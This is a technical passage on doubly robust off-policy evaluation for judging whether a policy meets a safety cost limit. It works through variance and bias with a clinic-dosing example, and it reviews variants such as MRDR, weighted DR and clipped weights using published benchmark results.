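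The direction of each error matters for safety. In the clinic, the model underestimates the harm of the high dose and the analyst overstates how often the doctors gave it, so the correction is too small and the estimate too low. If the analyst had instead put the logging probability at 0.05, the ratio for the high dose would be 10 and the estimate would average 0.19. That errs on the cautious side, but it is slightly further from the truth than the model's uncorrected estimate of 0.038. Combining two wrong parts can thus be worse than using one of them alone. Dudík and colleagues likewise say that none of the three estimators is best in every case.

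This mistake would be easy to catch, because with a logging probability of 0.2 the average weight in the log would be about 0.81 rather than 1, a gap too large to be due to chance in 1,000 records. Such mistakes are harder to catch when the probabilities vary from patient to patient, because overstatements for some patients can offset understatements for others and leave the average near 1.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) adds a caution about the table's first row. Double robustness means that the estimate is right on average if one of the two parts is exactly right, but a model fitted to a finite sample is not exactly right, even if it has the correct form. The clinic would have to estimate the high-dose harm rate from about 100 patients, with a standard error of 0.04. With the logging probability wrong by a factor of two, DR would remove only half of the error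 in that estimate.

### Many decisions

Jiang and Li extended the estimator to sequences by first rewriting per-decision importance sampling as a backward recursion. Let X_t be the estimated cost from step t onwards, with X_(H+1) = 0 after the last step:

X_t = ρ_t ( c_t + γ X_(t+1) )

Working back to X_1 gives the per-decision sum from the first section. In this form, though, each step looks like a one-decision problem: s_t is the context, a_t is the action, and c_t + γ X_(t+1) is the observed cost. The average of that observed cost is the true cost-to-go q(s_t, a_t). Jiang and Li could therefore apply the one-decision correction at every step:

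D_t = v̂(s_t) + ρ_t ( c_t + γ D_(t+1) − q̂(s_t, a_t) )

Again D_(H+1) = 0, and the DR estimate is the average of D_1 over the logged episodes. In an episode of fixed length, q̂ and v̂ should also depend on how many steps are left.

The proof of unbiasedness runs backwards from the end of the episode. After the last step, both D and the true cost-to-go are zero. Now suppose that D_(t+1) equals v(s_(t+1)) on average. Then c_t + γ D_(t+1) equals q(s_t, a_t) on average, by the recursion that defines the cost-to-go. Averaging D_t over the behaviour policy's actions in s_t gives

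E[ D_t | s_t ] = v̂(s_t) + Σ_a π(a | s_t) [ q(s_t, a) − q̂(s_t, a) ] = v̂(s_t) + v(s_t) − v̂(s_t) = v(s_t)

The property therefore holds at every step back to the first, and averaging v(s_1) over starting states gives J_c(π). The conditions are the same as for one decision, and the result holds even if the model is wrong at every step.

A two-step episode without discounting shows the arithmetic. Suppose the model predicts v̂(s_1) = 0.06, q̂(s_1, a_1) = 0.08, v̂(s_2) = 0.05 and q̂(s_2, a_2) = 0.10, the ratios are 2 and 3, and an accident at the second step costs 1. Then

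D_2 = 0.05 + 3 × (1 − 0.10) = 2.75

D_1 = 0.06 + 2 × (0 + 2.75 − 0.08) = 5.40

Without the accident, the same calculation gives −0.60. Single-episode estimates are therefore often values that a cost cannot take, and only their average is meaningful. When accidents are rare and the log is short, even the average can be negative.

Thomas and Brunskill (2016), in *Data-Efficient Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, multiplied out the recursion into a form that is easier to interpret:

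Ĵ_DR = (1/n) Σ_i v̂(s_1) + (1/n) Σ_i Σ_t γ^(t−1) ρ_1:t [ c_t + γ v̂(s_(t+1)) − q̂(s_t, a_t) ]

The states, actions, costs and ratios are those of episode i, and v̂ is zero after the last step. The bracket is the model's error over a single step, which is the difference between its estimates of the remaining cost before and after that step. The estimate before the step is q̂(s_t, a_t). Once the cost c_t and the next state are known, the estimate becomes c_t + γ v̂(s_(t+1)). In the two-step episode, the error is −0.03 at the first step, with a weight of 2, and 0.90 at the second, with a weight of 6. Adding the weighted errors to 0.06 gives 5.40 again.

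Grouping the same terms differently shows why the model can reduce variance:

Ĵ_DR = Ĵ_IS − (1/n) Σ_i Σ_t γ^(t−1) [ ρ_1:t q̂(s_t, a_t) − ρ_1:(t−1) v̂(s_t) ]

where ρ_1:0 is 1. The subtracted sum has an average of zero, since weighting q̂ by ρ_t and averaging over actions gives v̂. Statisticians call such a quantity a control variate. If X is a noisy estimate and Y has a mean of zero, then X − Y has the same mean as X, and its variance is

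Var(X − Y) = Var(X) + Var(Y) − 2 Cov(X, Y)

Subtracting Y from the importance sampling estimate X reduces the variance if twice the covariance of X and Y exceeds the variance of Y. With a good model, Y rises and falls with X, so much of the noise cancels. A bad model adds noise, as the absurd dosing model did.

Thomas and Brunskill derived DR by applying control variates repeatedly. They began with per-decision importance sampling and subtracted the model's prediction of each step's immediate cost, weighted in the same way. To keep the mean unchanged, they added back the prediction averaged over π's actions, which is less noisy because it needs the ratios only up to the previous step. This added term is still noisy, so they gave it its own control variate, which reaches one step further back, and continued to the start of the episode. Unlike Jiang and Li's recursion, this derivation does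 not require a known, finite episode length. Thomas and Brunskill also proved that the estimate converges to the true cost as the log grows if the episodes come from one behaviour policy or the cumulative ratios have an upper limit.

Both papers assume the behaviour policy is known. Estimated probabilities are riskier over many steps than in a single decision, because their errors multiply. If every ratio is 10% too low, the weight on the twentieth step is only 12% of its proper value. The correction for late accidents then almost disappears, leaving the estimate close to the model's prediction. If every ratio is 10% too high, the same weight is nearly seven times too large.

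### Why the model needs separate data

The proofs treat q̂ as a fixed function, but it isn't fixed if the analyst fits it to the same records used for the correction. Suppose, as an extreme case, that the clinic trains a model so flexible that it memorises each patient's outcome. For the dose a patient received, the model returns the recorded outcome, and for the other dose it returns the overall harm rate of about 0.038. The model makes no errors on the training records, so every correction is zero. Its average prediction for the target policy is 0.5 × 0.038 + 0.5 × 0.038 = 0.038. DR therefore gives the same estimate as the direct method, even though the ratios are exactly right and the log covers both doses.

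Now suppose the clinic fits the same model to one set of patients and applies the correction to another. The model was not fitted to the new patients, so it predicts about 0.038 for both doses. The correction then uses the model's actual prediction errors, and DR averages 0.110. Given the first set, the fitted model is a fixed function that does not depend on the second set, so the proof applies. *Learning from the Unseen* (2026) uses the same step to analyze logs with hidden actions.

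The target policy must also be independent of the records used to evaluate it, but Jiang and Li point out that the policy and the cost model don't have to be independent of each other. An analyst can therefore learn both from one part of the log and use the rest for the correction.

A single split wastes data, since the records used to fit the model do not contribute to the correction. Jiang and Li address this with k-fold DR. In the two-fold version, the analyst divides the log into halves A and B, fits a model on A and corrects it on B, then fits a second model on B and corrects it on A, and averages the two results. Each result is unbiased, so the average is too, and every episode helps to correct a model that was not fitted to it. However, the episodes' contributions are no longer independent, which complicates the exact confidence bounds that a safety test may need. *Debiased Off-Policy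 Evaluation for Recommendation Systems* (2020) uses the same method, usually called cross-fitting, in its estimator.

*More Efficient Off-Policy Evaluation through Regularized Targeted Learning* (2019) also splits the log, but it uses the second part to fit a small adjustment to the model by maximum likelihood, rather than to average the model's errors. It then computes the estimate from the adjusted model.

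In one set of runs, Thomas and Brunskill fitted the model on half of the episodes and corrected it on the other half. In another, they ignored the requirement for separate data and used all the episodes for both steps. Reusing the data invalidates their guarantees, but it gave lower mean squared errors, and they recommend it in practice. In a gridworld with deterministic moves and rewards, reuse made DR give exactly the same estimates as the plain model. This did no harm because the model was accurate.

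The advice is reasonable for minimising typical error but poor for checking a cost limit, where analysts add the correction because the model may be wrong. Thomas and Brunskill modelled small environments with tables of counts, which have far less capacity to memorise a log than a neural network.

### Jiang and Li's accuracy tests

Jiang and Li compared DR with per-decision importance sampling, its weighted variant and the plain model on three tasks. The weighted variant divides each cumulative ratio by the average ratio at that step, which adds some bias but lowers variance. For each task they learned a new policy and evaluated four mixtures of it with the behaviour policy, with the new policy's share at 100%, 75%, 50% or 25%.

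| | Mountain Car | Sailing | Donation appeals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Episodes for evaluation | 5,000 | 2,500 | 3,754 |
| Episodes used for the correction | 10 to 4,990, plus a two-fold version | 5 to 2,495, plus a two-fold version | all, two-fold |
| Cost model | Table over a grid of positions and speeds | Smoothing between similar states and actions | Nearly exact transitions, rough linear rewards |
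| Repetitions | Over 4,000 | Over 4,000 | About 5,000 |

In Mountain Car, an underpowered car has to climb a hill and receives a reward of −1 for every step until it arrives. The behaviour policy chose among three actions at random. Episodes typically last about 400 steps, which Jiang and Li considered too long for importance sampling, so they held each action for four steps and cut the length to 100. As they moved episodes from fitting the model to computing the correction, importance sampling improved and the model got worse. DR needs both parts and did best at an intermediate split, where it was more accurate for all four target policies than either form of importance sampling was with all 5,000 episodes.

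Even DR with a constant guess in place of a learned model usually beat importance sampling. The guess was that the car would keep incurring a cost until time ran out, which is a sensible starting point when every step has a cost. There is no equally good constant for a cost that is nearly always zero.

Sailing takes place on a 10-by-10 grid with a randomly changing wind, and the cost of each move depends on the direction of travel and the wind. The results were similar but less favourable to DR. For two of the four target policies, weighted importance sampling was as accurate as DR. For another, DR with the episodes split three fifths to two fifths clearly beat every other method, including the plain model, except two-fold DR, which was more accurate still.

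That advantage over the plain model was unusual. Thomas and Brunskill observe that the model alone tended to be more accurate than DR in these experiments. They attribute this to the one-step errors in the non-recursive formula, which large cumulative ratios magnify. In a random environment, these errors are not zero even for a perfect model, because the model can predict only the average outcome of a step. In a small random environment that their model could represent exactly, the plain model's mean squared error was about a tenth that of DR and the other weighted estimators.

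A lower average error in such tests does not make the plain model safer for judging whether a policy meets a cost limit. Jiang and Li could confirm the model's accuracy only by running the target policy. The comparison also slightly favours the weighted methods, because Jiang and Li clipped estimates to the range of possible values, which can only reduce an estimator's error.

The donation task used records of a charity's appeals to potential donors, with 22 steps per episode and 12 actions, such as sending a particular type of appeal or none. Nobody knew the true value of a new policy for the real donors, so Jiang and Li fitted a simulator to the records, treated it as the truth and used it to generate new logs with a random behaviour policy. They also changed the estimator to a variant called DR-v2, which replaces q̂(s_t, a_t) in the correction with the model's prediction for the current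 step plus γ v̂(s_(t+1)), using the next state that actually occurred. This removes much of the noise from random transitions. DR-v2 was the most accurate method for every target policy, beating weighted importance sampling when the target policy was far from the behaviour policy and the plain model when the two were close.

The test favoured DR-v2 because Jiang and Li estimated the model's transitions in the same way as the simulator's, so the model's were almost exactly right. DR-v2 is unbiased only if the model's transitions are exactly right. Jiang and Li bound its bias by ε V_max (γ + γ² + … + γ^H), where V_max is the largest possible total and ε limits the summed error in the transition probabilities from any state and action. Over 22 undiscounted steps, an ε of 0.01 allows a bias of up to 22% of V_max. A safety cost estimate is biased downward when the model underestimates the chance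 of entering states it correctly labels as dangerous, and exact importance ratios do not correct this bias.

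## How much variance the correction removes when costs are rare

With correct importance ratios and adequate coverage, DR and importance sampling are both unbiased, so the only reason to prefer DR is lower variance. Jiang and Li derived an exact formula for DR's variance, which implies a much smaller reduction for rare accidents than their benchmark results suggest, unless the model can predict who will be harmed.

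### Where the noise comes from

Let Δ(s, a) = q̂(s, a) − q(s, a) be the model's error in the cost-to-go. Rearranging the DR recursion gives

D_t = v(s_t) + [ v̂(s_t) − v(s_t) − ρ_t Δ(s_t, a_t) ] + ρ_t ( c_t − c̄_t ) + γ ρ_t ( D_(t+1) − D̄_(t+1) )

where c̄_t and D̄_(t+1) are the averages of c_t and D_(t+1) given s_t and a_t. Each piece after v(s_t) averages zero given what came before it, so the variances add up:

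Var[D_t] = Var[ v(s_t) ] + E[ Var( ρ_t Δ(s_t, a_t) | s_t ) ] + E[ ρ_t² Var( c_t | s_t, a_t ) ] + γ² E[ ρ_t² Var( D_(t+1) | s_t, a_t ) ]

The variances and averages are conditional on the states and actions before step t. Dividing Var[D_1] by n gives the variance of the estimate from n episodes.

Var[v(s_t)] is state noise, because some states are more dangerous than others and the log holds a random sample of them. The term with Δ is action noise, which comes from the behaviour policy's random choice of action. The term with c_t is cost noise, because the same action in the same state only sometimes leads to harm. The last term adds the noise from later steps, including random transitions, to the variance at step t after multiplying it by the squared ratio.

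The model affects only the action noise in the estimator's variance. Importance sampling is DR with q̂ = 0, so its action noise comes from the costs-to-go, and a perfect model removes all of it. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* likewise describes the benefit as a reduction in action-induced variance. Jiang and Li also prove that, without further assumptions about the environment, no unbiased estimator can have lower variance than DR with a perfect model.

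This helps to explain why DR beat importance sampling for every target policy in Mountain Car. An action in a given state always has the same effect there, and every step has the same cost, so a model could remove all the noise except that from the random starting state. Accidents suit DR much less well, because most of the noise comes from whether the accident happens.

### Knowing the rate of harm

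Suppose a single decision has a cost c that is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. Since c² equals c, importance sampling has a weighted second moment of ρ²p. A perfect model reduces this to ρ²p(1 − p), which removes a fraction p of it. The reduction is 20% when the harm rate p is 0.20 and only 1% when it is 0.01.

The table applies the formula to the dosing example. The last column gives the number of records needed for a standard error of 0.005, half the distance between the true cost and the limit.

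| Estimator | State noise | Action noise | Cost noise | Total variance per record | Records needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling | 0 | 0.088 | 0.405 | 0.493 | 19,700 |
| DR, model ignores the dose | 0 | 0.061 | 0.405 | 0.466 | 18,600 |
| DR, exact harm rate for each dose | 0 | 0 | 0.405 | 0.405 | 16,200 |
| DR, exact rates plus a blood test | 0.023 | 0 | 0.180 | 0.203 | 8,100 |
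| DR, harm fully predictable | 0.053 | 0 | 0 | 0.053 | 2,100 |

Even with the exact harm rate for each dose, DR removes only 18% of the variance. With 1,000 records, the standard error falls from 0.022 to 0.020, and the point estimate is still below the limit in nearly a third of logs.

High-dose patients account for 0.400 of the remaining variance of 0.405, because the behaviour policy gave that dose to only one patient in ten. *Offline Policy Learning with Weight Clipping and Heaviside Composite Optimization* (2026) shows that DR's variance scales with the inverse of the logging probability. If the clinic had given the high dose to one patient in 100, the variance with exact harm rates would be about 4.0, ten times as large.

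### Knowing who will be harmed

Now suppose patients differ in ways recorded in the log, while the average harm rates stay the same. In the extreme case, 2% of patients come to harm at either dose, a further 18% come to harm only at the high dose, and the recorded features identify both groups. A model that uses those features predicts every outcome correctly, so there is no cost noise. The only remaining noise is the state noise of 0.053, which comes from chance variation in how many vulnerable patients are in the log. The chance that the point estimate falls below the limit drops to about one in twelve.

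The table's blood test is a more realistic case. It marks a fifth of patients, whose harm rate at the high dose is 0.80, compared with 0.05 for everyone else, so the average is still 0.20. A model with these rates cannot predict with certainty who will be harmed, but it removes 59% of the variance of importance sampling.

Jeunen (2026), in *Unifying On- and Off-Policy Variance Reduction Methods*, gives a simple rule for such cases. He studies randomised online experiments, where analysts often subtract a prediction from each outcome before comparing two groups, and proves that this adjustment is equivalent to DR with a model that ignores the action. If the prediction is well scaled, the variance that remains is

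Var(Y) × (1 − r²)

where Y is the outcome and r is its correlation with the prediction. For the blood test, r is 0.75 among high-dose patients, so the model removes 56% of the variance in their outcomes. A correlation of 0.5 would remove only a quarter, and removing 90% takes a correlation of about 0.95.

Such correlations are hard to reach when harm is rare. Suppose one patient in 1,000 comes to harm, and a risk score identifies a group of 1% of patients that includes everyone harmed, with each patient in the group having a 10% chance of harm. Most doctors would be glad to have this score, but its r² is only about 0.10, so about 90% of the variance in outcomes remains.

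One of Jeunen's results does not carry over to a cost limit. In a comparison of two groups, a prediction that is too high by the same amount for everyone does no harm, because the error cancels in the difference. A comparison of one policy's cost with a fixed limit has no such cancellation, so a constant error k in the model adds k² times the variance of the importance ratios to the variance of DR, but no bias.

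### Rare accidents over many steps

In the hazard example, where the accident probability is 0.01 per step, suppose the behaviour policy takes the target policy's action half the time. The ratio is then 2 for a matching action and 0 otherwise. This mismatch is fairly mild, but the ratios multiply over 20 steps. The variance per episode is about 17,500 for importance sampling and 17,000 for DR with a perfect model, which is 3% lower.

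This calculation has to keep the cost noise and the noise of later steps in one term. Jiang and Li's proof assumes that the cost and the next state are independent given the state and action, which is false when an accident ends the episode.

About half of this variance comes from accidents at the twentieth step after 20 matching actions, which occur about once in 127 million episodes. A standard error estimated from 10,000 episodes will therefore almost always be far too small.

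The same problem appears in a large benchmark. *Empirical Study of Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (Voloshin, Le and colleagues, 2019) tested 33 estimators in eight environments and counted how often each came within 10% of the lowest error. The figures below are for long episodes and very different policies, in environments that a table of states can represent exactly.

| | Deterministic environment and rewards | Random environment or rewards |
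|---|---|---|
| Fitted Q evaluation alone | 15.8% | 31.2% |
| DR with the same model | 17.5% | 2.1% |

Voloshin and colleagues use Jiang and Li's formula to explain why DR does poorly in random environments, where cumulative ratios amplify the noise from transitions. They also found methods using these ratios to be sensitive to sparse rewards, the closest equivalent to rare accidents. However, the comparison favors the plain model because an exact table of states rules out misspecification, which is the main reason to want a correction.

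### Removing transition noise with DR-v2

DR-v2, the variant that Jiang and Li used in the donation task, bases the prediction it subtracts on the state that actually came next, so a move to an unusually dangerous state no longer counts as a prediction error. In its exact form, the estimator multiplies the predicted cost-to-go from that state by a ratio of transition probabilities:

γ v̂(s_(t+1)) × T̂(s_(t+1) | s_t, a_t) / T(s_(t+1) | s_t, a_t)

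Averaging over the true transitions T cancels the denominator and leaves the model's own average, so the estimator is unbiased even if the model is wrong. But T is unknown, so Jiang and Li set the ratio to 1, which assumes that the learned transitions are right. *Double Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Off-Policy Evaluation in Markov Decision Processes* (2019) calls a model with known transitions "very restrictive and unrealistic".

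The bias bound for DR-v2 follows by working back from the end of the episode. With ε again as the limit on the transition error and V_max as the largest predicted total,

bias at step t ≤ γ × ( bias at step t + 1 + ε V_max )

The importance ratios average 1, so they do not enlarge the bound. Summing over the steps gives the total that limited the bias in the donation task.

This bias can cancel the whole correction for accidents. Suppose an accident in the hazard example is a move to a crash state, to which the model correctly assigns a cost of 1. The analyst fits the transitions on part of the log that contains no accidents, so the model gives the crash state a probability of zero and predicts a cost of zero for the policy. If the rest of the log contains an accident, ordinary DR counts it as a prediction error of 1, multiplies that error by its importance weight and adds the result to the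 estimate. DR-v2 subtracts the crash state's predicted cost of 1 from the observed cost of 1, so the accident adds nothing to the estimate.

DR-v2 returns zero however many accidents the second part contains. With the exact ratio, the subtracted prediction would be multiplied by 0/0.01, which is zero, and every accident would count in full. The bias bound is about 0.4 here, which correctly indicates a large error, but computing it requires the true accident probability. DR-v2 therefore suits problems where the transitions are well known and the costs are not, and the reverse is true when the accident rate is unknown.

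### Fitting the model to reduce variance

An ordinary cost model minimises prediction error on the log, which is not the same as minimising DR's variance. Farajtabar, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2018), in *More Robust Doubly Robust Off-policy Evaluation*, proposed choosing the model that minimises this variance, a method they call more robust doubly robust (MRDR). They could not use Jiang and Li's formula as the objective because Δ contains the unknown true cost-to-go, so they rewrote the variance in a form that lets the analyst use the log to estimate every part that depends on the model.

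The result is simplest for one decision and a target policy that always takes the same action in a given state. If b is the behaviour policy's probability of that action, the action noise is the average of Δ² (1 − b)/b. Only a fraction b of the records have the right action, so each of them needs a further factor of 1/b, and MRDR chooses q̂ to minimise

(1/n) Σ_i 1{ a_i = π(s_i) } × (1 − b_i)/b_i² × ( c_i − q̂(s_i, a_i) )²

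The indicator 1{…} drops the records with other actions. A record's weight is 0.12 when b is 0.9, 2 when b is 0.5 and 90 when b is 0.1, whereas the ordinary importance weights are 1.1, 2 and 10. MRDR therefore gives the most weight to records of actions that the behaviour policy rarely took.

The choice of weights makes little difference if the model can represent the true costs, since with enough data the best fit is then the same under any positive weights. It matters when the model is too simple to be right everywhere. In the clinic, where both policies randomise, a more general version of the objective applies. The dose-blind model must make the same prediction for everyone, and the prediction that minimises DR's variance is 0.2225, higher than the true harm rate at either dose. It is 0.0225 too high for the high dose and 0.2025 too high for the low dose. Both errors become 0.1125 when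 multiplied by their ratios of 5 and 0.556. The average estimate is then the same whichever dose a patient received, so the action noise vanishes and the variance falls to 0.405, all of it cost noise, as it does with exact harm rates.

A model fitted in this way should never be used on its own to predict cost. Here it would predict a cost of 0.22, twice the true value, and in other settings it could predict too low a cost. For example, if the behaviour policy gave each dose half the time and the target policy gave the high dose to one patient in ten, the best constant would be slightly below zero.

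### How MRDR performed

Farajtabar and colleagues tested MRDR on classification datasets turned into one-decision problems, following Dudík and colleagues. On the four datasets in the main text, each with five behaviour policies, MRDR had a lower error than DR in all 20 comparisons. It reduced error by between 4%, on images of vehicles, and 58%, on handwritten digits. These tasks suit the method because the input often determines the correct label and there is little cost noise.

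They also compared the methods on five sequential tasks with five log sizes each. MRDR had a lower error than DR in 24 of the 25 comparisons, by up to 26%. The table shows the errors for the largest log in each task.

| | Episodes for the correction | Model alone | Importance sampling | DR | MRDR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelFail (model cannot see the full state) | 512 | 0.072 | 0.395 | 0.048 | 0.038 |
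| ModelWin (random transitions, good model) | 512 | 0.062 | 0.556 | 0.897 | 0.668 |
| Maze | 2,048 | 1.78 | 0.90 | 0.39 | 0.31 |
| Mountain Car | 2,048 | 10.9 | 2.5 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| Cart Pole | 512 | 3.80 | 0.31 | 0.085 | 0.079 |

ModelWin is the exception. MRDR improved on DR there, but importance sampling was better than both, and the plain model had less than a tenth of MRDR's error. MRDR's different way of fitting the model did not remove the noise from random transitions.

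Later tests were less favourable to MRDR. Kallus and Uehara (2019), in *Intrinsically Efficient, Stable, and Bounded Off-Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, compared it with DR on three classification datasets, using three behaviour policies for each. MRDR was worse than DR in six of the nine cases. It was better only when the behaviour policy chose labels uniformly at random, which was the largest mismatch tested. In a windy gridworld with 250 episodes, MRDR's error was 0.28 and DR's was 0.17.

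Kallus and Uehara blame overfitting in the classification tests, where MRDR had to fit many parameters (216 on one dataset) to a noisy estimate of the variance. Long episodes make that estimate noisier because the objective contains squared cumulative ratios. In the hazard example, a record at the last step could have a squared ratio of 2^38, or about 275 billion, so a single episode could determine the fit.

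Their alternative, called REG, fits q̂ in the usual way and then chooses only a constant and a scaling factor to minimise the estimated variance:

m(s, a) = ζ_1 + ζ_2 q̂(s, a)

The analyst then uses m in place of q̂ in the correction. Setting both numbers to 0 gives importance sampling, and setting them to 0 and 1 gives DR, so with enough data REG is at least as accurate as either. For sequences, the two numbers can differ between steps. In the same gridworld test, REG's error was 0.09, about half that of DR. In Mountain Car with 3,000 episodes, REG's error was 1.0, compared with 1.4 for DR and 1.5 for MRDR.

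Voloshin and colleagues' benchmark suggests that MRDR is worth using in DR when the model class is too simple for the task. In those experiments, DR with an MRDR model came close to the lowest error 18.6% of the time, compared with 5.9% for DR with fitted Q evaluation. The MRDR model used without the correction never came close. Across all the experiments, the figures for DR were 7.4% with MRDR and 12.9% with fitted Q evaluation.

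## Normalised and clipped weights, and the direction of their bias

When accidents are rare, even a perfect cost model leaves DR with most of the variance of importance sampling, because large ratios still multiply the part of the cost that the model cannot predict. An analyst can reduce the variance by rescaling the weights to sum to one or by capping the largest. Both methods introduce bias, and the direction of that bias matters a great deal for a cost limit.

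### Weights that sum to one

The weighted doubly robust estimator (WDR), which Thomas and Brunskill introduced, divides each cumulative ratio by the total of the cumulative ratios at that step:

w_t = ρ_1:t / (sum of ρ_1:t over all n episodes)

Ĵ_WDR = (1/n) Σ_i v̂(s_1) + Σ_i Σ_t γ^(t−1) w_t [ c_t + γ v̂(s_(t+1)) − q̂(s_t, a_t) ]

DR has the same form, with weights of ρ_1:t / n. Those ratios average 1 over many logs, but in a single log their average may be well above or below 1, which makes the correction too large or too small. Dividing by the sum of the ratios instead of n removes this source of noise. It also prevents any episode from having a weight above 1, so the correction at each step stays within the range of the errors in the log.

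Suppose there is one decision and the model's predictions are too high by the same amount k for every action. Its prediction for the target policy is then also too high by k. WDR subtracts exactly k, whereas DR subtracts k times the average ratio, which equals k only in expectation. In the dosing example, WDR therefore gives the same estimate with any model that predicts one harm rate for everyone. Its standard error with 1,000 records is 0.021, barely below DR's 0.022. With the absurd model in which the high dose always causes harm and the low dose never does, WDR's standard error is 0.030, compared with 0.043 for DR.

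### The bias in small logs

With a single episode, every weight is 1. Thomas and Brunskill conclude that WDR is then an unbiased estimator of the behaviour policy's value, and that its average moves towards the target policy's value as episodes accumulate. This is true for some models but not for all. Setting the weights to 1 and rearranging the formula gives

Ĵ_WDR = Σ_t γ^(t−1) c_t + Σ_t γ^(t−1) [ v̂(s_t) − q̂(s_t, a_t) ]

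The first sum averages to the behaviour policy's cost. The second is the model's estimate of how much more the target policy's actions would cost than the logged actions. If the model predicts the same cost for every action, as the dose-blind model does, the second sum is zero and the average estimate from one record is 0.038, the harm rate under the clinic's current policy. The exact model predicts a difference of 0.110 − 0.038 = 0.072, which brings the average to 0.110, the target policy's true cost.

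With an exact model, WDR is unbiased for a log of any size, because the weights at step t depend only on what happened up to the action at that step, and the exact model's error from then on averages zero. The bias of WDR therefore comes from errors in the model. With the dose-blind model, the bias shrinks as follows.

| Records in the log | Average WDR estimate, dose-blind model |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.038 |
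| 10 | 0.089 |
| 20 | 0.099 |
| 100 | 0.108 |
| 1,000 | 0.110 |

With a poor model and little data, WDR is biased towards the cost of the logging policy. That policy is often safer than the one being evaluated, because organisations tend to collect data with cautious policies before considering bolder ones, and the bias then makes false acceptance more likely. The bias is in the cautious direction when the logging policy is the more dangerous one, as in the FrozenLake log that Le and colleagues collected with mostly random actions.

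Rescaling can also hide gaps in the log's coverage. An average ratio well below 1 can indicate such a gap, but the rescaled weights sum to one whatever the log contains. Small logs are especially prone to these gaps. Under the clinic's current policy, a log of ten records has a 35% chance of containing no high-dose patient. The analyst should therefore check the average ratio before rescaling.

### Consistency and long episodes

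Thomas and Brunskill prove that WDR, like DR, is consistent, meaning that it converges to the true cost as the log grows, even if the model is wrong. The conditions are nearly the same as for DR. The log must have coverage, and either a single behaviour policy must have produced it in episodes of limited length or the cumulative ratios must be bounded, as they are when the states, actions and steps are finite in number. The proof relies on the average ratio at each step converging to 1, so dividing by it has no effect in the limit.

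The upper limit can be any finite number, so the theorem does not show how much data is enough. In the hazard example, if the behaviour policy takes the target policy's action half the time, the limit is 2^20, or about a million. Suppose the log has 10,000 episodes and the model predicts no accidents. Only about one such log in 13,000 would contain an accident at the twentieth step after 20 matching actions. DR is right on average because it gives that accident a weight of about 105, whereas WDR can give it a weight of at most 1. The last seven steps should contribute 0.060 to the estimated cost, but under WDR they contribute at most 0.011 on average, so the estimate is biased towards the model's prediction of zero.

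Thomas and Brunskill accept some bias partly because exact confidence bounds, which benefit from an unbiased estimator, often need an impractical amount of data. Analysts commonly use approximate bounds instead, such as the bootstrap, which recomputes the estimate on random resamples of the log. This argument is reasonable for ranking policies by likely performance but weaker for a cost limit, because resampling a log that contains no late accidents cannot produce one.

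### WDR on gridworlds

WDR has nevertheless been impressively accurate in tests. Thomas and Brunskill tested it in, among other environments, a 4-by-4 gridworld with four actions, deterministic moves and rewards, and episodes of up to 100 steps. They made the model slightly wrong by giving it an episode length of 101, which distorted its predictions near the end. With two nearly deterministic policies that produce long episodes, WDR's mean squared error over 128 trials was at least ten times lower than that of every other method, including DR and the plain model. The advantage remained about tenfold when they fitted the model on half the data and corrected it on the other half.

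The advantage depended on the policies. When the behaviour policy chose actions uniformly at random and episodes were shorter, WDR and DR performed about equally well, and with enough data both beat the plain model, but only slightly. Across all their environments, WDR was the most accurate of the methods that use full importance weights, but it did not always beat the plain model, so they developed MAGIC, which blends WDR with the plain model.

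Voloshin and colleagues also ran gridworld tests in many configurations. In two of these, with seven cost models each, WDR had a lower error than DR in 13 of the 14 comparisons. The table shows the relative mean squared error for three of the cost models in one of these two configurations.

| Cost model | Model alone | DR | WDR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted Q evaluation | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.015 |
| Learned dynamics | 0.70 | 3.5 | 0.58 |
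| MRDR | 4.3 | 140 | 15 |

A bad cost model still increased the error after rescaling. In the same configuration, weighted importance sampling of whole episodes, which uses no cost model, had an error of 0.14, lower than that of WDR with five of the seven models.

### Capping the ratios

Clipping replaces any ratio above a chosen cap with the cap. Lichtenberg, Buchholz and colleagues (2023), in *Double Clipping*, prove that this biases importance sampling downward when outcomes cannot be negative, unless every clipped record has an expected outcome of zero. They call the bias pessimistic because they estimate rewards, but underestimating a cost is optimistic.

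In the dosing example, a cap of 2 lowers the high-dose ratio from 5 to 2 and leaves the low-dose ratio unchanged. The importance sampling estimate then averages 0.1 × 2 × 0.20 + 0.9 × 0.56 × 0.02 = 0.05, less than half the true cost. Its standard error with 1,000 records falls from 0.022 to 0.009, giving a 95% interval of about 0.03 to 0.07. The clinic would therefore confidently accept a policy that violates the limit. *Offline Policy Learning with Weight Clipping and Heaviside Composite Optimization* gives a guarantee for learning from clipped weights, with a bias term proportional to the estimated probability that a weight exceeds the cap. That probability can be small even when clipping causes a large bias. Only a tenth of the clinic's patients received the high dose, but that dose accounts for 0.10 of the target policy's cost of 0.11.

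Lichtenberg and colleagues propose offsetting the bias by also raising the smallest ratios to a floor. As the cap and floor both approach 1, the estimate approaches the plain average of the log, which is the behaviour policy's cost. In a synthetic test with 300 records, using both gave a lower mean squared error than a cap alone. The floor helps much less when the target policy is riskier than the behaviour policy, because it adds weight to actions the target policy takes less often, and those actions cause little harm. With a cap of 1.5 and a floor of 2/3, the clinic's estimate would average 0.042, compared with 0.040 for the cap alone.

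### The direction of the error in clipped DR

Su, Dimakopoulou and colleagues (2019), in *Doubly robust off-policy evaluation with shrinkage*, apply smaller weights to DR for single decisions. Let ρ̂ be the reduced ratio, which lies between 0 and ρ. Their expression for the bias, rewritten as an average over the target policy's actions and with its sign kept, is

bias = E_π[ (1 − ρ̂/ρ) × ( q̂(s, a) − q(s, a) ) ]

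Full weights correct all of the model's error. Reducing a weight from ρ to ρ̂ leaves a fraction 1 − ρ̂/ρ of the error uncorrected. For the high dose, which has a ratio of 5, a cap of 2 leaves 1 − 2/5, or 60%. Clipped DR is therefore biased in the direction of the model's error on the actions whose ratios exceed the cap. Importance sampling is equivalent to DR with a model that predicts zero cost everywhere, so clipping always biases it downward.

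| Cost model | Model alone | DR | DR with ratios capped at 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero everywhere (importance sampling) | 0 | 0.110 | 0.050 |
| Ignores the dose, predicts 0.038 | 0.038 | 0.110 | 0.061 |
| Ignores the dose, predicts 0.12 | 0.120 | 0.110 | 0.086 |
| Exact | 0.110 | 0.110 | 0.110 |
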